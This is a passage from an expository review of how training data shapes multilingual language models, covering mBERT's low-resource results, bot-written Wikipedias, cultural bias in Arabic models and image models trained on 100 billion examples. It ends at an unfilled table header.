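Adding Swahili text to a corpus should make a model better at Swahili, but a Swahili translation of an article about Paris adds no information about Kenya or Tanzania. mBERT is a good case for separating the effect on languages from the effect on regions, because Google added whole Wikipedias to its training data, regardless of subject.

### How well mBERT learned each language

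In *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) tested mBERT on 99 of its 104 languages. The Wikipedias in these languages range from 15.5 gigabytes for English to 10 megabytes for Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria. The broadest test was name recognition, in which a system marks the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. Wu and Dredze trained mBERT further on labelled sentences in each language and compared it with a 2017 system that does not use BERT. They scored both systems by F1, which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its answers that are right (100 is perfect).

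The table averages their results by the size of each language's Wikipedia, measured as a compressed file.

| Size of Wikipedia | Languages | 2017 system | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 44 MB | 29 | 86.3 | 78.9 |
| 44 to 177 MB | 27 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| 177 MB to 1.4 GB | 32 | 88.5 | 91.9 |
| Over 1.4 GB | 11 | 90.3 | 86.7 |

mBERT did better than the older system in the middle of the range and worse at both ends. For the smallest 30% of languages, Wu and Dredze advise against relying on mBERT alone. In Yoruba it scored 80.5 and the older system 94.0, and it was also behind in Swahili (88.9 against 93.4) and Malagasy (96.6 against 98.7). The result for Afrikaans is unclear, because the paper gives the older system's score as 85.7 in one table and 94.0 in another. mBERT scored 93.4.

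A language with a small Wikipedia usually also had few labelled sentences, sometimes only 100, because the test data came from Wikipedia. When Wu and Dredze predicted mBERT's score from both, each doubling of the labelled data was associated with a rise of 2.9 points and each doubling of the Wikipedia with a fall of 1.4 points. mBERT's low scores in these languages are therefore not in themselves evidence of poor pre-training. The comparison with the older system is more informative, since that system also had little labelled data.

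### Too little text or too many languages?

mBERT might do badly in Yoruba because 103 other languages compete with it for the same parameters, or because 10 megabytes of text is too little to learn from. To find out, Wu and Dredze trained separate BERT models on the Wikipedias of four languages: Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba. If crowding were the main problem, a model with only one language to learn should do better.

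It did not. The table gives the name-recognition scores, using the best of four training set-ups for each single-language model.

| Language | Tokens of text | Single-language BERT | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 21.8 million | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Afrikaans | 28.8 million | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| Mongolian | 6.4 million | 58.9 | 64.7 |
| Yoruba | 0.9 million | 80.2 | 80.5 |

The researchers also tested the models on grammatical tasks in Latvian and Afrikaans. A single-language model beat mBERT on only one of these tasks, by less than a tenth of a point.

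They then trained two models on pairs of related languages, Latvian with Lithuanian and Afrikaans with Dutch. The Afrikaans model spent half its training on Dutch, yet it scored 91.8 in name recognition, compared with 90.9 for an Afrikaans-only model of the same design. Latvian gained only 0.2 points, perhaps because Lithuanian has no more text than Latvian, whereas Dutch has over ten times as much as Afrikaans. Both paired models still scored below mBERT in name recognition. For a language with so little text, the benefit of learning from other languages seems to outweigh the model capacity they take up.

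Each single-language model trained for only about 20 hours on one graphics card, which put it at a disadvantage. The Latvian and Afrikaans models were still improving when training stopped, so a longer run might have matched mBERT. More training would probably not have helped the Mongolian and Yoruba models, which had begun to memorise their training text and were no longer getting better at predicting new text. The Yoruba results also varied from 70.8 to 80.2 depending on the set-up, so mBERT's lead of 0.3 points there is weak evidence that it is better.

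Conneau and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the problem is a shortage of text. They trained single-language BERT models on Wikipedia and on a much larger collection of web pages, then tested whether the models could judge if one sentence follows from another. In Swahili and Urdu, models pre-trained on Wikipedia did about as well as models with no pre-training. Using the web pages instead raised accuracy from 60.1% to 70.8% in Swahili and from 57.3% to 65.1% in Urdu, but only from 84.5% to 86.7% in English. The researchers estimate that a BERT model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text, many times what Wikipedia had in Yoruba.

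This is the clearest case so far in which more data corrected a disadvantage, and it did so where the shortage was greatest. However, the test sentences were translated from English, so the result shows that the models learned Swahili, but not whether they learned more about East Africa.

### How much room additional languages need

Adding languages can still lower accuracy once a model covers many of them. When Conneau and colleagues went from 7 languages to 15 in a model of fixed size, accuracy improved for Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, it fell for all the languages they tested. Developers can change which languages lose accuracy by adjusting how often each appears in training, but training a fixed-size model on more Swahili and Urdu made it worse at English and French.

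*ATLAS*, which draws on 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters, put numbers on the trade-off. Its researchers modelled the average penalty *L* that a model incurs when predicting text in one of its languages as

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the language concerned. $L_\infty$ is the penalty that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments. The exponent φ was 0.11. Because it is positive, each added language raises the penalty due to limited parameters, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. The exponent ψ was −0.04, so each added language slightly lowers the penalty due to limited text, because the model can apply what it learns in one language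 to another.

According to the fitted formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without losing quality in any of them needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The computing power needed rises about 3.8-fold, nearly in proportion to the number of languages.

Extending this rule from one language to 104 suggests that the model would have to be about three times as large, but mBERT's layers are no bigger than BERT's. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes equal amounts of text in every language, and mBERT had very unequal amounts.

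How well a model handles a language also depends on which other languages it is trained on. *ATLAS* gave pairs of languages a transfer score, where 0 means the second language neither helped nor hindered the first. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so interference was more common than help. Closely related pairs, such as Spanish and Catalan, did help each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. *ATLAS* measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the other scores from other training runs.

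### The limits of repetition

If a small language lacks text, the cheapest response is to repeat what there is (upsampling). *ATLAS* includes a formula for how much this is worth. If a language has *U* tokens of distinct text and the model sees *D* tokens in total, repetition included, then once *D* exceeds *U* the text is worth

$$U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

tokens of fresh text, where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Take 0.5 as an invented value for λ. Five passes through the text are then worth about 2.7 times the original text, and even endless repetition is worth no more than three times. In the experiments, Hindi and Swahili showed strongly diminishing returns of this kind.

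A better sampling schedule can reduce the time the model takes to learn all it can from the 10 megabytes of Yoruba text, but it cannot add articles.

A shortage of text also affects whether a language should have its own model. For models with 2 billion parameters, *ATLAS* found that further training of a multilingual model gave better results than training one from scratch until the training run reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The web corpus that Conneau and colleagues collected in 2019 has 56 million tokens of Hausa, a major West African language, so a run of 144 billion tokens would go through that text more than 2,500 times. Larger Hausa collections exist now, but for most African languages a multilingual model remains the sensible starting point.

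Marone and colleagues trained mmBERT in stages to avoid repeating text too often. They started with 60 languages, went up to 110, and added more than 1,700 others only for the last 100 billion tokens, about 3% of the total. They reasoned that a model already trained on the first 110 languages would learn quickly from little text. A model trained on Icelandic, for example, has less to learn about Faroese.

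They tested this on two of the languages added late, Faroese and Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. They compared versions of the model whose final training stage covered either 110 languages or all 1,833. Including all the languages raised the F1 score on reading questions by 12.1 points in Tigrinya, from about 18 to 30, and by 15.4 points in Faroese, from about 59 to 75. In Faroese, the finished model scored higher than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025 and are far larger.

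The gains are large for so little text. The experiment shows that adding the text helped, but it does not test whether adding it late was better, because no version of mmBERT had all 1,833 languages from the beginning. It also covers only two languages, and the score in Tigrinya remained low. In both tests, the model has to find an answer in a passage it is given, so the scores measure reading ability rather than knowledge of Eritrea or the Faroe Islands.

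Large general-purpose models have had a similar gap between languages. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) compiled results for three models released in 2024 and 2025. On reading questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 77% in African languages and 87% in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. Google's smaller Gemma 3 averaged 61% and 90%. The passages were translations of the same texts, so subject matter cannot explain the difference. Azime and colleagues suspect that it is partly due to a shortage of African-language training text.

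### What the added text was about

Google chose most of mBERT's 104 languages by the size of their Wikipedias, which depends more on who edits them than on how many people speak the language. Only four of the languages are native to sub-Saharan Africa: Afrikaans, Malagasy, Swahili and Yoruba. The list omits Hausa, Amharic, Igbo, Somali and Zulu, but includes three regional languages of Italy (Lombard, Piedmontese and Sicilian) and two invented languages, Ido and Volapük.

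African languages are still scarce in more recent sources. In a June 2025 count by Azime and colleagues, Wikipedias in 53 African languages together held less than 5% of all Wikipedia articles, about as many as the German Wikipedia alone. African languages made up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web pages that supplied most of mmBERT's multilingual text.

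Even a large Wikipedia may contain little about the places where people speak its language. Cebuano, which has about 20 million speakers in the Philippines, is the extreme example. Wu and Dredze put its Wikipedia at 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes, in the same size band as the Italian, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese and Chinese Wikipedias. That is at least eight times the combined size of the Wikipedias in mBERT's four sub-Saharan languages. If Google's sampling followed these file sizes, mBERT saw Cebuano text 30 to 50 times as often as Yoruba text, even after the adjustment in favour of small languages.

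A program called Lsjbot, written by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, generated nearly all the articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia by filling in sentence templates with information from databases. Johansson, who is not fluent in Cebuano, chose it because it is his wife's native language. In July 2015, when the edition had 1.21 million articles, 95.8% of them were about species and other groups of living things and 3.3% were about towns and communities. Bots had earlier created ten thousand articles on the municipalities of France. By August 2017, the year before Google released mBERT, the edition had more than five million articles.

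A corpus can gain gigabytes of text in a Philippine language but very little information about the Philippines. Some of the added text was about France, which English text already covers well.

Template text is also poor material for learning a language. If a hundred thousand articles begin "X is a species of beetle in the family Y", a model that has learned the template can fill in "species" or "family" almost without error, and it learns nothing from further examples about how people use the language.

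mBERT's results in Cebuano fit this explanation. It scored 72.4 in name recognition, against 96.3 for the older system. In Waray, another Philippine language whose Wikipedia Lsjbot mostly wrote, it scored 78.0 against 94.9, although the average for languages with Wikipedias of that size was 91.3. Wu and Dredze do not discuss these two results.

Two results cast doubt on this explanation, however. mBERT also scored only 74.0 in Japanese, although people wrote most of the Japanese Wikipedia. In Swedish it scored 95.4, better than the older system, even though Lsjbot wrote much of the Swedish Wikipedia too. Swedish also has many articles by human editors, and mBERT's training data includes several closely related languages, so bot-written text may do little harm when a model has enough other text to learn from.

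### Text by people who do not speak the language

Lsjbot drew on databases and used fixed sentences that a speaker could correct once for all articles. Other small Wikipedias have worse problems. In August 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written tens of thousands of articles for the Scots Wikipedia, many of them in English with altered spelling. Google had trained mBERT on the whole of that Wikipedia two years earlier.

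mBERT scored 79.1 for name recognition in Scots, but this score cannot show how much the false Scots affected the model. The test sentences came from the same Wikipedia, so a model that had learned invented Scots would have been tested on invented Scots. The same weakness applies to the Cebuano and Waray scores, and to any test built from the source that supplied the training text.

Machine translation has since made such text much easier to produce. In September 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. If developers train new translation systems on these articles, the systems may learn the errors of the old ones. Translated articles also keep the original's choice of subjects and point of view, and the original is usually in English, so even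 a flawless translation adds little new information for a model already trained on English Wikipedia.

Wikipedia's editions have different policies on language models. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned using them to write articles, but it still allows editors to use them to translate articles from other editions. Its many editors can check such translations more easily than the handful of active volunteers on a small Wikipedia can.

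Replacing Wikipedia with web text does not avoid the problem. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues asked volunteers to inspect samples from 205 web corpora, each covering one language or language pair. At least 15 of the corpora contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Some corpora were labeled with the wrong language. The worst problems were in languages with few resources, where automatic language detection is least reliable.

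Developers have since taken more care. The team that built MADLAD-400, the corpus behind *ATLAS*, inspected and filtered its text language by language. But Marone and colleagues note that text in smaller languages tends to be worse because there is less to filter, and the version of FineWeb2 they used, which was filtered for high quality, covers only 20 languages. For a language such as Tigrinya, strict filtering could leave too little text to train on.

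Adding data sometimes appears to fail because the text is poor. If half of a language's corpus is mistranslated or mislabelled, doubling it from the same source also doubles the errors. A small amount of text by fluent speakers might then help more, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

### Language is a poor guide to country

Even good text in a language may cover only some of the countries where people speak it. *AtlasNLP* catalogues 13,462 records of datasets described in papers on language technology. For 74% of the records, it could not establish which countries the dataset represents, even with indirect evidence. This is partly because it did not infer a country from a widespread language alone, so a dataset in Swahili did not count as Kenyan or Tanzanian without further evidence.

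Where they did find direct evidence, the distribution varied greatly between languages:

- For Chinese, 89% of the records represented China.
- For Portuguese, Brazil and Portugal accounted for about 69%, leaving less than a third for Angola, Mozambique and all other countries.
- For French, France, Switzerland and Canada accounted for about 63%, although more French speakers live in Africa than in Europe.
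- For English, the United States, the United Kingdom and India accounted for about half.

A developer who adds French text to cover Senegal may thus mostly add text about France. The catalogue's percentages describe research datasets and do not apply to the much larger corpora used for pre-training. But the same difficulty arises with those corpora, since developers usually report how much text a corpus has in each language and seldom report which countries it discusses.

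The people who choose the text often work in other countries, too. Of the 37 datasets in *AtlasNLP* that represent Nigeria and have a known origin, only 22% involved a Nigerian institution. The figure was 11% for Egypt, 60% for the United States and 75% for China. Researchers abroad, some of whom may be Nigerian, can build good datasets, but they may be less likely to know which local sources a web search misses.

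Language and region coincide more closely in some cases than in others. Much of the Basque text that improved Llama 2 was news, and Basque newspapers write about the Basque Country. Yoruba newspapers presumably write about south-western Nigeria. Nigerian newspapers in English would also add text about Nigeria, without adding a new language.

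## Single-language and multilingual models compared in Arabic and five European languages

Arabic has more than 400 million daily users in over twenty countries. Researchers compared models trained only on Arabic with models that divide their parameters among a hundred languages. The Arabic-only models had a small and inconsistent advantage in handling Arab names and dishes. The advantage should have been much larger if text in a language mostly described the places where people speak it.

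### A score for Arab and Western names

*Having Beer after Prayer?* collected about 20,000 Arab and Western names of people, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, football clubs and places of worship. It also took 628 sentences from Arabic tweets and blanked out one name in each. In 250 of the sentences only an Arab name fits, for example because the writer mentions cooking an Arab meal. The other 378 are neutral.

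Their Cultural Bias Score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the Western name a higher probability than the Arab one. For a sentence *t*, Arab names $a_1$ to $a_N$ and Western names $b_1$ to $b_M$, it is

$$\text{CBS} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[P(b_j \mid t) > P(a_i \mid t)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. Suppose that a model gives maqluba a probability of 4% and kabsa 0.1%, and gives pizza 2%, lasagne 1% and goulash 0.05%. Maqluba beats all three Western dishes, but kabsa loses to pizza and lasagne. The Western dish wins two of the six pairs, so the score is 33%, even though the model's first choice is an Arab dish.

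In the sentences that call for an Arab name, the ideal score is 0%. A model that ranked names at random would score 50%.

| Model | Training languages | Arab sentences | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBERT | Arabic | 46% | 48% |
| MARBERT | Arabic (tweets only) | 49% | 50% |
| CAMeLBERT | Arabic | 57% | 60% |
| mBERT | 104 | 49% | 50% |
| XLM-R (large) | 100 | 54% | 56% |
| GigaBERT | Arabic and English | 54% | 56% |
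| Jais | Arabic and English | 51% | 52% |
| BLOOM | 46 | 63% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | Undisclosed | 62% | 61% |

A score near 50% is better described as a failure to use the context, although the researchers describe all these scores as signs of Western bias. For most of the models, a clear reference to Arab culture lowered the score by only one to three points. BLOOM and GPT-3.5, however, lean towards Western names, and the Arab context did not reduce this.

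The researchers also conclude that multilingual models are more Western than Arabic-only ones. Among BERT-type models, the nine Arabic-only ones averaged 51% and the five multilingual ones 53%. That difference is much smaller than the range among the Arabic-only models, and mBERT scored lower than six of them. The high scores of BLOOM and GPT-3.5 may be due more to their size or training text than to the number of languages.

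The averages also hide large differences between kinds of names. mBERT ranked church names above mosque names in 80% of pairs, but it ranked Western football clubs higher in only 33%. The sentences used to compare churches and mosques included one about night prayers during Ramadan. Part of the difference may come from how the score treats names that a model splits into pieces. The score averages the probabilities of the pieces, so a long name can score high if its later pieces are easy to predict from the first.

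### How much Arabic text comes from English

An Arabic-only model can still learn mostly about the West if its Arabic text discusses Western subjects. To compare sources, the same researchers trained simple models that predict a word from the three before it on six Arabic corpora. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score, followed by those trained on international news and web pages. The models trained on local news and tweets had the lowest scores.

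The source of the training data seems to matter less in larger models. mBERT was trained only on Wikipedia, the most Western source, and MARBERT only on tweets, one of the least Western, but both scored 49%.

The study also includes AraBERT, an Arabic-only model, after its developers continued its pre-training on 60 million tweets. This raised the average score of the smaller version from 49% to 50% and lowered that of the larger one from 48% to 47%. In both versions, the preference for Western names weakened for food, drink, clothing and places of worship, but strengthened for women's names, cities, authors and football clubs.

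Translation could explain why Arabic web pages mention so many Western things. The researchers cite a study that found a large share of the web was machine-translated, though it did not examine these corpora. Their own evidence is indirect. Arabic speakers usually omit the pronoun "I" because the verb expresses it, so Arabic text that keeps the pronoun resembles a translation from English. When the researchers removed the pronoun from the neutral sentences, the score fell in 16 of 21 models. BLOOM's score fell by four points, but most changes were under two points, and scores varied by up to five points between repeated runs.

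Developers also add translated text on purpose. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) reports that the model's developers translated 18 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and books, which made up a quarter of its Arabic text. Jais still scored 51%, far below BLOOM, so a large share of translated text does not necessarily make a model favour Western names.

Translated text remains common. In *Jais 3* (2026), natural Arabic makes up about 19% of the text for continued pre-training, while translated and synthetic Arabic make up about 38%, because there was far too little natural Arabic for the planned amount of training. The finished models scored 9 to 35 points higher on Arabic tests than the general-purpose models they were built on. Some of that gain came from later stages of training, and a model can improve at Arabic without learning more about Arab countries.

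### The same names in Arabic and English

The first study tested models only in Arabic. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, enlarged the collection to 58,086 names, each in Arabic and English, and called it CAMeL-2. They had BERT-type models mark the names in a sentence, and had larger models such as Llama 3.3 copy the right name from a longer text. The answer is always in the text, so the tests measure whether a model can recognise a name, not whether it can supply facts about the place or dish.

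The table gives F1 scores for XLM-R and the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.3.

| Model and names | Arabic: Arab | Arabic: Western | English: Arab | English: Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, places | 64 | 91 | 90 | 96 |
| XLM-R, women's names | 62 | 83 | 98 | 96 |
| XLM-R, dishes | 64 | 74 | 92 | 90 |
| Llama 3.3, places | 81 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3, women's names | 63 | 77 | 100 | 99 |
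| Llama 3.3, dishes | 84 | 85 | 96 | 98 |

In Arabic, XLM-R was 27 points worse at recognising Arab places than Western ones. In English the gap was 6 points, and for women's names and dishes it disappeared. The models were also better in English at choosing Arab names for sentences that call for them, except for food and drink. More English training text about Arab countries cannot fully explain these results, because the gap in Arabic is between two sets of names in the same language.

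Training only on Arabic did not close the gap either. ARBERT, the Arabic-only model with the lowest Cultural Bias Score, was 29 points worse on Arab places than on Western ones. But its gap for women's names was 6 points, compared with 20 for XLM-R.

*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) criticises Naous and Xu for not defining "cultural bias" concretely. This matters here because Naous and Xu's explanation for much of the gap has little to do with culture. Many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words, whereas most Western names in Arabic are transliterations with no other meaning. An Arabic speaker from a town whose name is also an ordinary word gets worse results whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether more text would help.

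### Why very common Arab names lead to errors

Naous and Xu counted how often each Arab name appears in a large web corpus. The models did best on names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. They did worse on names with fewer than ten, as one would expect, but also on names with more than a million. Similarly, frequent words are harder to identify than rare ones in BERT's embeddings. Naous and Xu examined four possible causes.

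First, many frequent names have a second meaning. "Maqluba" is a dish of rice and vegetables but also means "flipped", so a model may read it as a description. For each Arab country, the researchers took the 100 places that the corpus mentions most and looked up their names in a dictionary. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell as the share of names with another meaning rose, and was between 40% and 60% for some countries. Accuracy was highest for the Comoros, where most place names come from Comorian and mean nothing else in Arabic. For Western countries it was near 90%, and in English the problem disappeared.

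Capital letters help in English, but they explain only part of the difference. Naous and Xu measured how much the part of speech of common personal names varies from sentence to sentence, on a scale where 0 means no variation. Arabic scored 0.80, English in lower case 0.27 and English with capitals 0.10.

When a town's name is also an ordinary word, adding more text of the same kind doesn't change how often the word refers to the town. If the word occurs a million times and refers to the town in 1% of cases, doubling the corpus adds 10,000 examples of the town and 990,000 of the ordinary word. The extra examples could still help the model learn which contexts signal a town. Adding sentences chosen because they mention the town would increase its share of the examples.

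The second possible cause is that some Arab names are spelled the same as words in other languages that use the Arabic script. Naous and Xu give the example of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane, whose name is also a Persian word for "weight". The more often an Arab name appeared in text in Persian, Urdu and similar languages, the worse the models did on it, particularly for places and dishes. The effect was weaker for personal names, perhaps because speakers of those languages use them as names too.

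Adding such languages to a multilingual corpus could therefore make a model worse at recognising Arab places. But the evidence is only a correlation, and the two causes may partly overlap. Persian and Urdu have borrowed many words from Arabic, so a name that is common in Persian text may well be an ordinary Arabic word too. The second cause also cannot explain ARBERT's 29-point gap, since ARBERT was trained only on Arabic.

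The third cause is the vocabulary. A town whose name is a common word shares a single token with that word, so the model starts from the same numbers for both. A rare name that is split into several tokens is more distinctive. Models did worst on single-token names, especially ambiguous ones, and better on names with several tokens. Having its own token helped a country's name in BERT's fill-in-the-blank test, where the model had to produce the word, but a single token is a handicap here because the model has to tell what the word refers to.

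The fourth cause follows from the third. A model with more Arabic tokens stores more common words whole, including words that are also names. Among names with a single token, accuracy was highest in models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies and dropped sharply in those with very large ones (ARBERT has about 93,000 Arabic tokens). If developers add Arabic text to a corpus before building the vocabulary, more Arabic words will be frequent enough to get their own tokens, which could worsen the problem.

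This last step is the least certain. The models also differ in size, training text and design, and a larger vocabulary changes which names have a single token. Training models that differ only in vocabulary is needed to isolate its effect. Conneau and colleagues controlled for this in their experiments with XLM-R and found that a larger vocabulary improved accuracy on sentence tasks.

### Larger models and more Arabic text

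Larger models made fewer errors with both ambiguous and unambiguous names, and accuracy rose with the number of parameters in every family of models that Naous and Xu tested at several sizes. Models with around 70 billion parameters still barely reached 70% on frequent places with ambiguous names, while most reached nearly 90% on the others. Models in one family usually share most of their training text, so this improvement probably comes from size more than from data. A larger model can make better use of the context that shows whether a word is a town's name or an ordinary word.

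More Arabic text helped with some names. AceGPT-v2, a version of Llama 3 adapted to Arabic through further training, recognised 89% of Arab dishes and 79% of Western ones, whereas Llama 3.3 did about equally well on both. AceGPT-v2 also did much better than Llama 3.3 on Arab women's names (78% against 63%), but slightly worse on Arab places (79% against 81%), where ambiguity is a particular problem. The comparison is imperfect because Llama 3.3 is a later model than the one AceGPT-v2 started from.

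The best language for additional training may depend on the model. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) describes further training existing models on people's preferences between answers about Arab culture. Llama and Jais models did best with examples in both Arabic and English, while a Qwen model did best with English examples alone, even when tested in Arabic. Llama and Jais could have benefited from the number of examples, since the combined set was larger than the Arabic or English set alone.

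Arabic is not typical of all non-Western languages. In *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) built similar tests for nine Asian languages. In sentences where only a local name fits, four large multilingual models usually ranked Western names above local ones in 30% to 40% of comparisons. But when the models had to copy a name out of a text, they were usually more accurate with local names. The main exceptions were Vietnamese and Urdu, where Llama and Qwen did better with Western names. A shared script cannot explain both exceptions, because Urdu uses the Arabic script and Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet.

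Naous and colleagues also found that models with more tokens for a language's script tended to choose local names more often. The finding about large Arabic vocabularies concerns a different task, recognising single-token names in a text, so the two results do not directly conflict. A large vocabulary could indicate plentiful training text, which helps a model choose suitable names, but it could also make some of those names harder to recognise.

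### An equal-shares trial in five European languages

All these comparisons use already trained models that differ in many ways. For *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained six models of their own. They trained five on one language each (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish) and the sixth on all five languages, with 20% of its text from each. All six models had the same layers and about 2.6 billion parameters, and were trained on 52 billion tokens from similar kinds of sources.

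Unlike the comparison between BERT and mBERT, this trial keeps the amount of text constant and gives each language an equal share. One remaining difference is that the multilingual model's vocabulary is three times as large, which brings the model to 2.8 billion parameters. As with mBERT, there was only one model of each kind, so chance could affect the results.

The researchers measured stereotypes with machine translations of two English tests. One consists of pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "John ran into his old football friend" and the same sentence about Shaniqua. For each pair, they compared the probabilities the model assigns to the shared words given each name. A model without stereotypes should assign the higher probability to the stereotyped version in half of the pairs. The multilingual model came closer to half than the corresponding single-language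 model in all five languages.

The other test asks questions about people from two groups. Half of the texts do not contain the answer, and for those the correct response is "unknown". The multilingual model was more accurate overall than the single-language models, doing much better when the answer was missing but somewhat worse when it was present. The researchers suggest that the mixture of languages made it more cautious. But indiscriminate caution raises overall accuracy on this test, since a model that always chose "unknown" would get 50% right, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options.

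A simpler explanation is that the multilingual model was weaker. On a reading test with four options, where guessing would get 25% right, it scored between 27% and 30%, depending on the language, and the single-language models scored between 32% and 35%. Nie and colleagues attribute its lower scores to being trained on only a fifth as much text in each language. A model that has barely learned how words relate to each other will favour the stereotyped sentence about half the time, so it will seem free of stereotypes.

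Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues (2023), in *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*, used a measure that allows for this. Their test offers a stereotyped option, an option that contradicts the stereotype and a meaningless one. Let *L* be the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, and *S* the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The combined score is

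$$L \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100 - S)}{50}$$

A perfect model scores 100 and a random one 50. A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72, higher than the random model, although the random model shows no preference for stereotypes. Nie and colleagues did not calculate a combined score, so it is unclear how much of the multilingual model's advantage would remain if they had.

Öztürk and colleagues tested finished models in English, German, French, Spanish and Turkish. English-only models had the strongest stereotypes, and a multilingual version of GPT-2 sometimes showed the opposite of the stereotype. Results varied considerably between languages and types of model. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) likewise reports, in its overview of later studies, that stereotypes differ between languages without a single pattern.

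Even if the equal-shares result holds up, it does not show that *adding* text in other languages reduces stereotypes. The multilingual model was trained on no more text than the others, and four-fifths of the text a single-language model would have seen was replaced with text in other languages. To test the effect of adding text, a multilingual model would need 52 billion tokens in each language, or 260 billion in total, and more training.

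Stereotyping is also a different problem from the one in the country studies, and progress on one may not bring progress on the other. An ideal model would treat the two groups in a sentence pair alike, but it would also need to distinguish Uganda from Kenya. A model with identical embeddings for the two countries would show no stereotype favouring either, but it would have the defect that Zhou and colleagues looked for in BERT.

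### Rich countries and prestigious jobs

Libovický found that four multilingual sentence models ranked European countries largely by GDP and by whether they were in the East or the West. Because such a ranking can also become a stereotype about people, Libovický then tested whether the models link a country's rank with the status of its people's jobs.

He first put 60 occupations, from surgeon to dishwasher, into sentences about prestige and found the direction in which their embeddings varied most. This direction separated high-status from low-status jobs with 85% to 93% accuracy. He then measured where the countries fell along it. In three models, their order was almost unrelated to GDP (correlations of 0.08 or 0.09). In the fourth, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, the correlation was 0.41, and the direction separated Eastern from Western Europe in nine of the 13 languages.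 Software built on such a model could rate a job applicant differently because of nationality.

Libovický had no single-language models for comparison, so he could not test whether multilingual training had strengthened or weakened the link with wealth. The agreement between languages also comes partly from how developers train such models. The model with the strongest correlation with GDP had learned from translated sentence pairs to reproduce the embeddings of an English-only model. When it places countries in the same order in Greek and Czech as in English, this is largely a result of that training, whatever Greek and Czech writers say about those countries.

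## Image models trained on up to 100 billion examples

In most comparisons of language models, extra text comes with other changes, such as new languages or a different vocabulary. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this problem in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) by training the same image models on 1, 10 and 100 billion captioned images from a single source. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that more data can help. With the largest corpus, the models became much better at telling which country a photo came from, but hardly better at naming the objects in it.

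### How a model learns from captions

These models have two parts. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. During training, the program takes a batch of about 32,000 images with their captions and compares every image with every caption. It adjusts both parts so that each image's embedding moves closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of the other captions.

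In SigLIP, the method Google's researchers used, the penalty for one image and one caption is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-z(ts - b)}\right)$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and *z* is 1 if the caption belongs to the image and −1 if it does not. Training also adjusts *t* and *b*. If *t* is 10, *b* is 5 and the similarity is 0.8, the penalty is 0.05 for the right caption and 3.05 for a wrong one.

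A trained model can name the object in a photo without further training by comparing the photo with phrases such as "a photo of a stove" and picking the closest. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a second test, which measures how well a photo's country can be predicted from its embedding. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a few labelled photos from each country and used it to predict the country of new photos. This test uses only the image part of the model.

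Both studies used photos from Dollar Street and GeoDE. Dollar Street shows household items in 63 countries and records each household's income. GeoDE shows 40 kinds of everyday objects in six world regions. The researchers also used ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition whose photos come mostly from a few Western countries.

### Ten times as many different images

Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion captioned images from the web, removing only harmful images and personal information. They drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion from this set. They trained small, medium and large models, the largest with about 600 million parameters. Each model processed 100 billion examples in total, so a model of a given size used the same computing power whether it went through the smallest dataset a hundred times or the largest once.

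Random sampling keeps the share of each language and country about the same in every corpus. For example, 0.036% of the web pages were in Telugu, a language of southern India, so every model was trained on about 36 million Telugu examples. These were 360,000 different examples repeated a hundred times in the smallest corpus, and 36 million different examples used once in the largest. The large model picked the right Telugu caption for an image 3.6% of the time after training on the smallest corpus, 26.9% with the middle one and 34.7% with the largest. More data of the same mixture can therefore greatly improve results for a language with a small share of the data.

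The table gives the large model's error rates on other tests.

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
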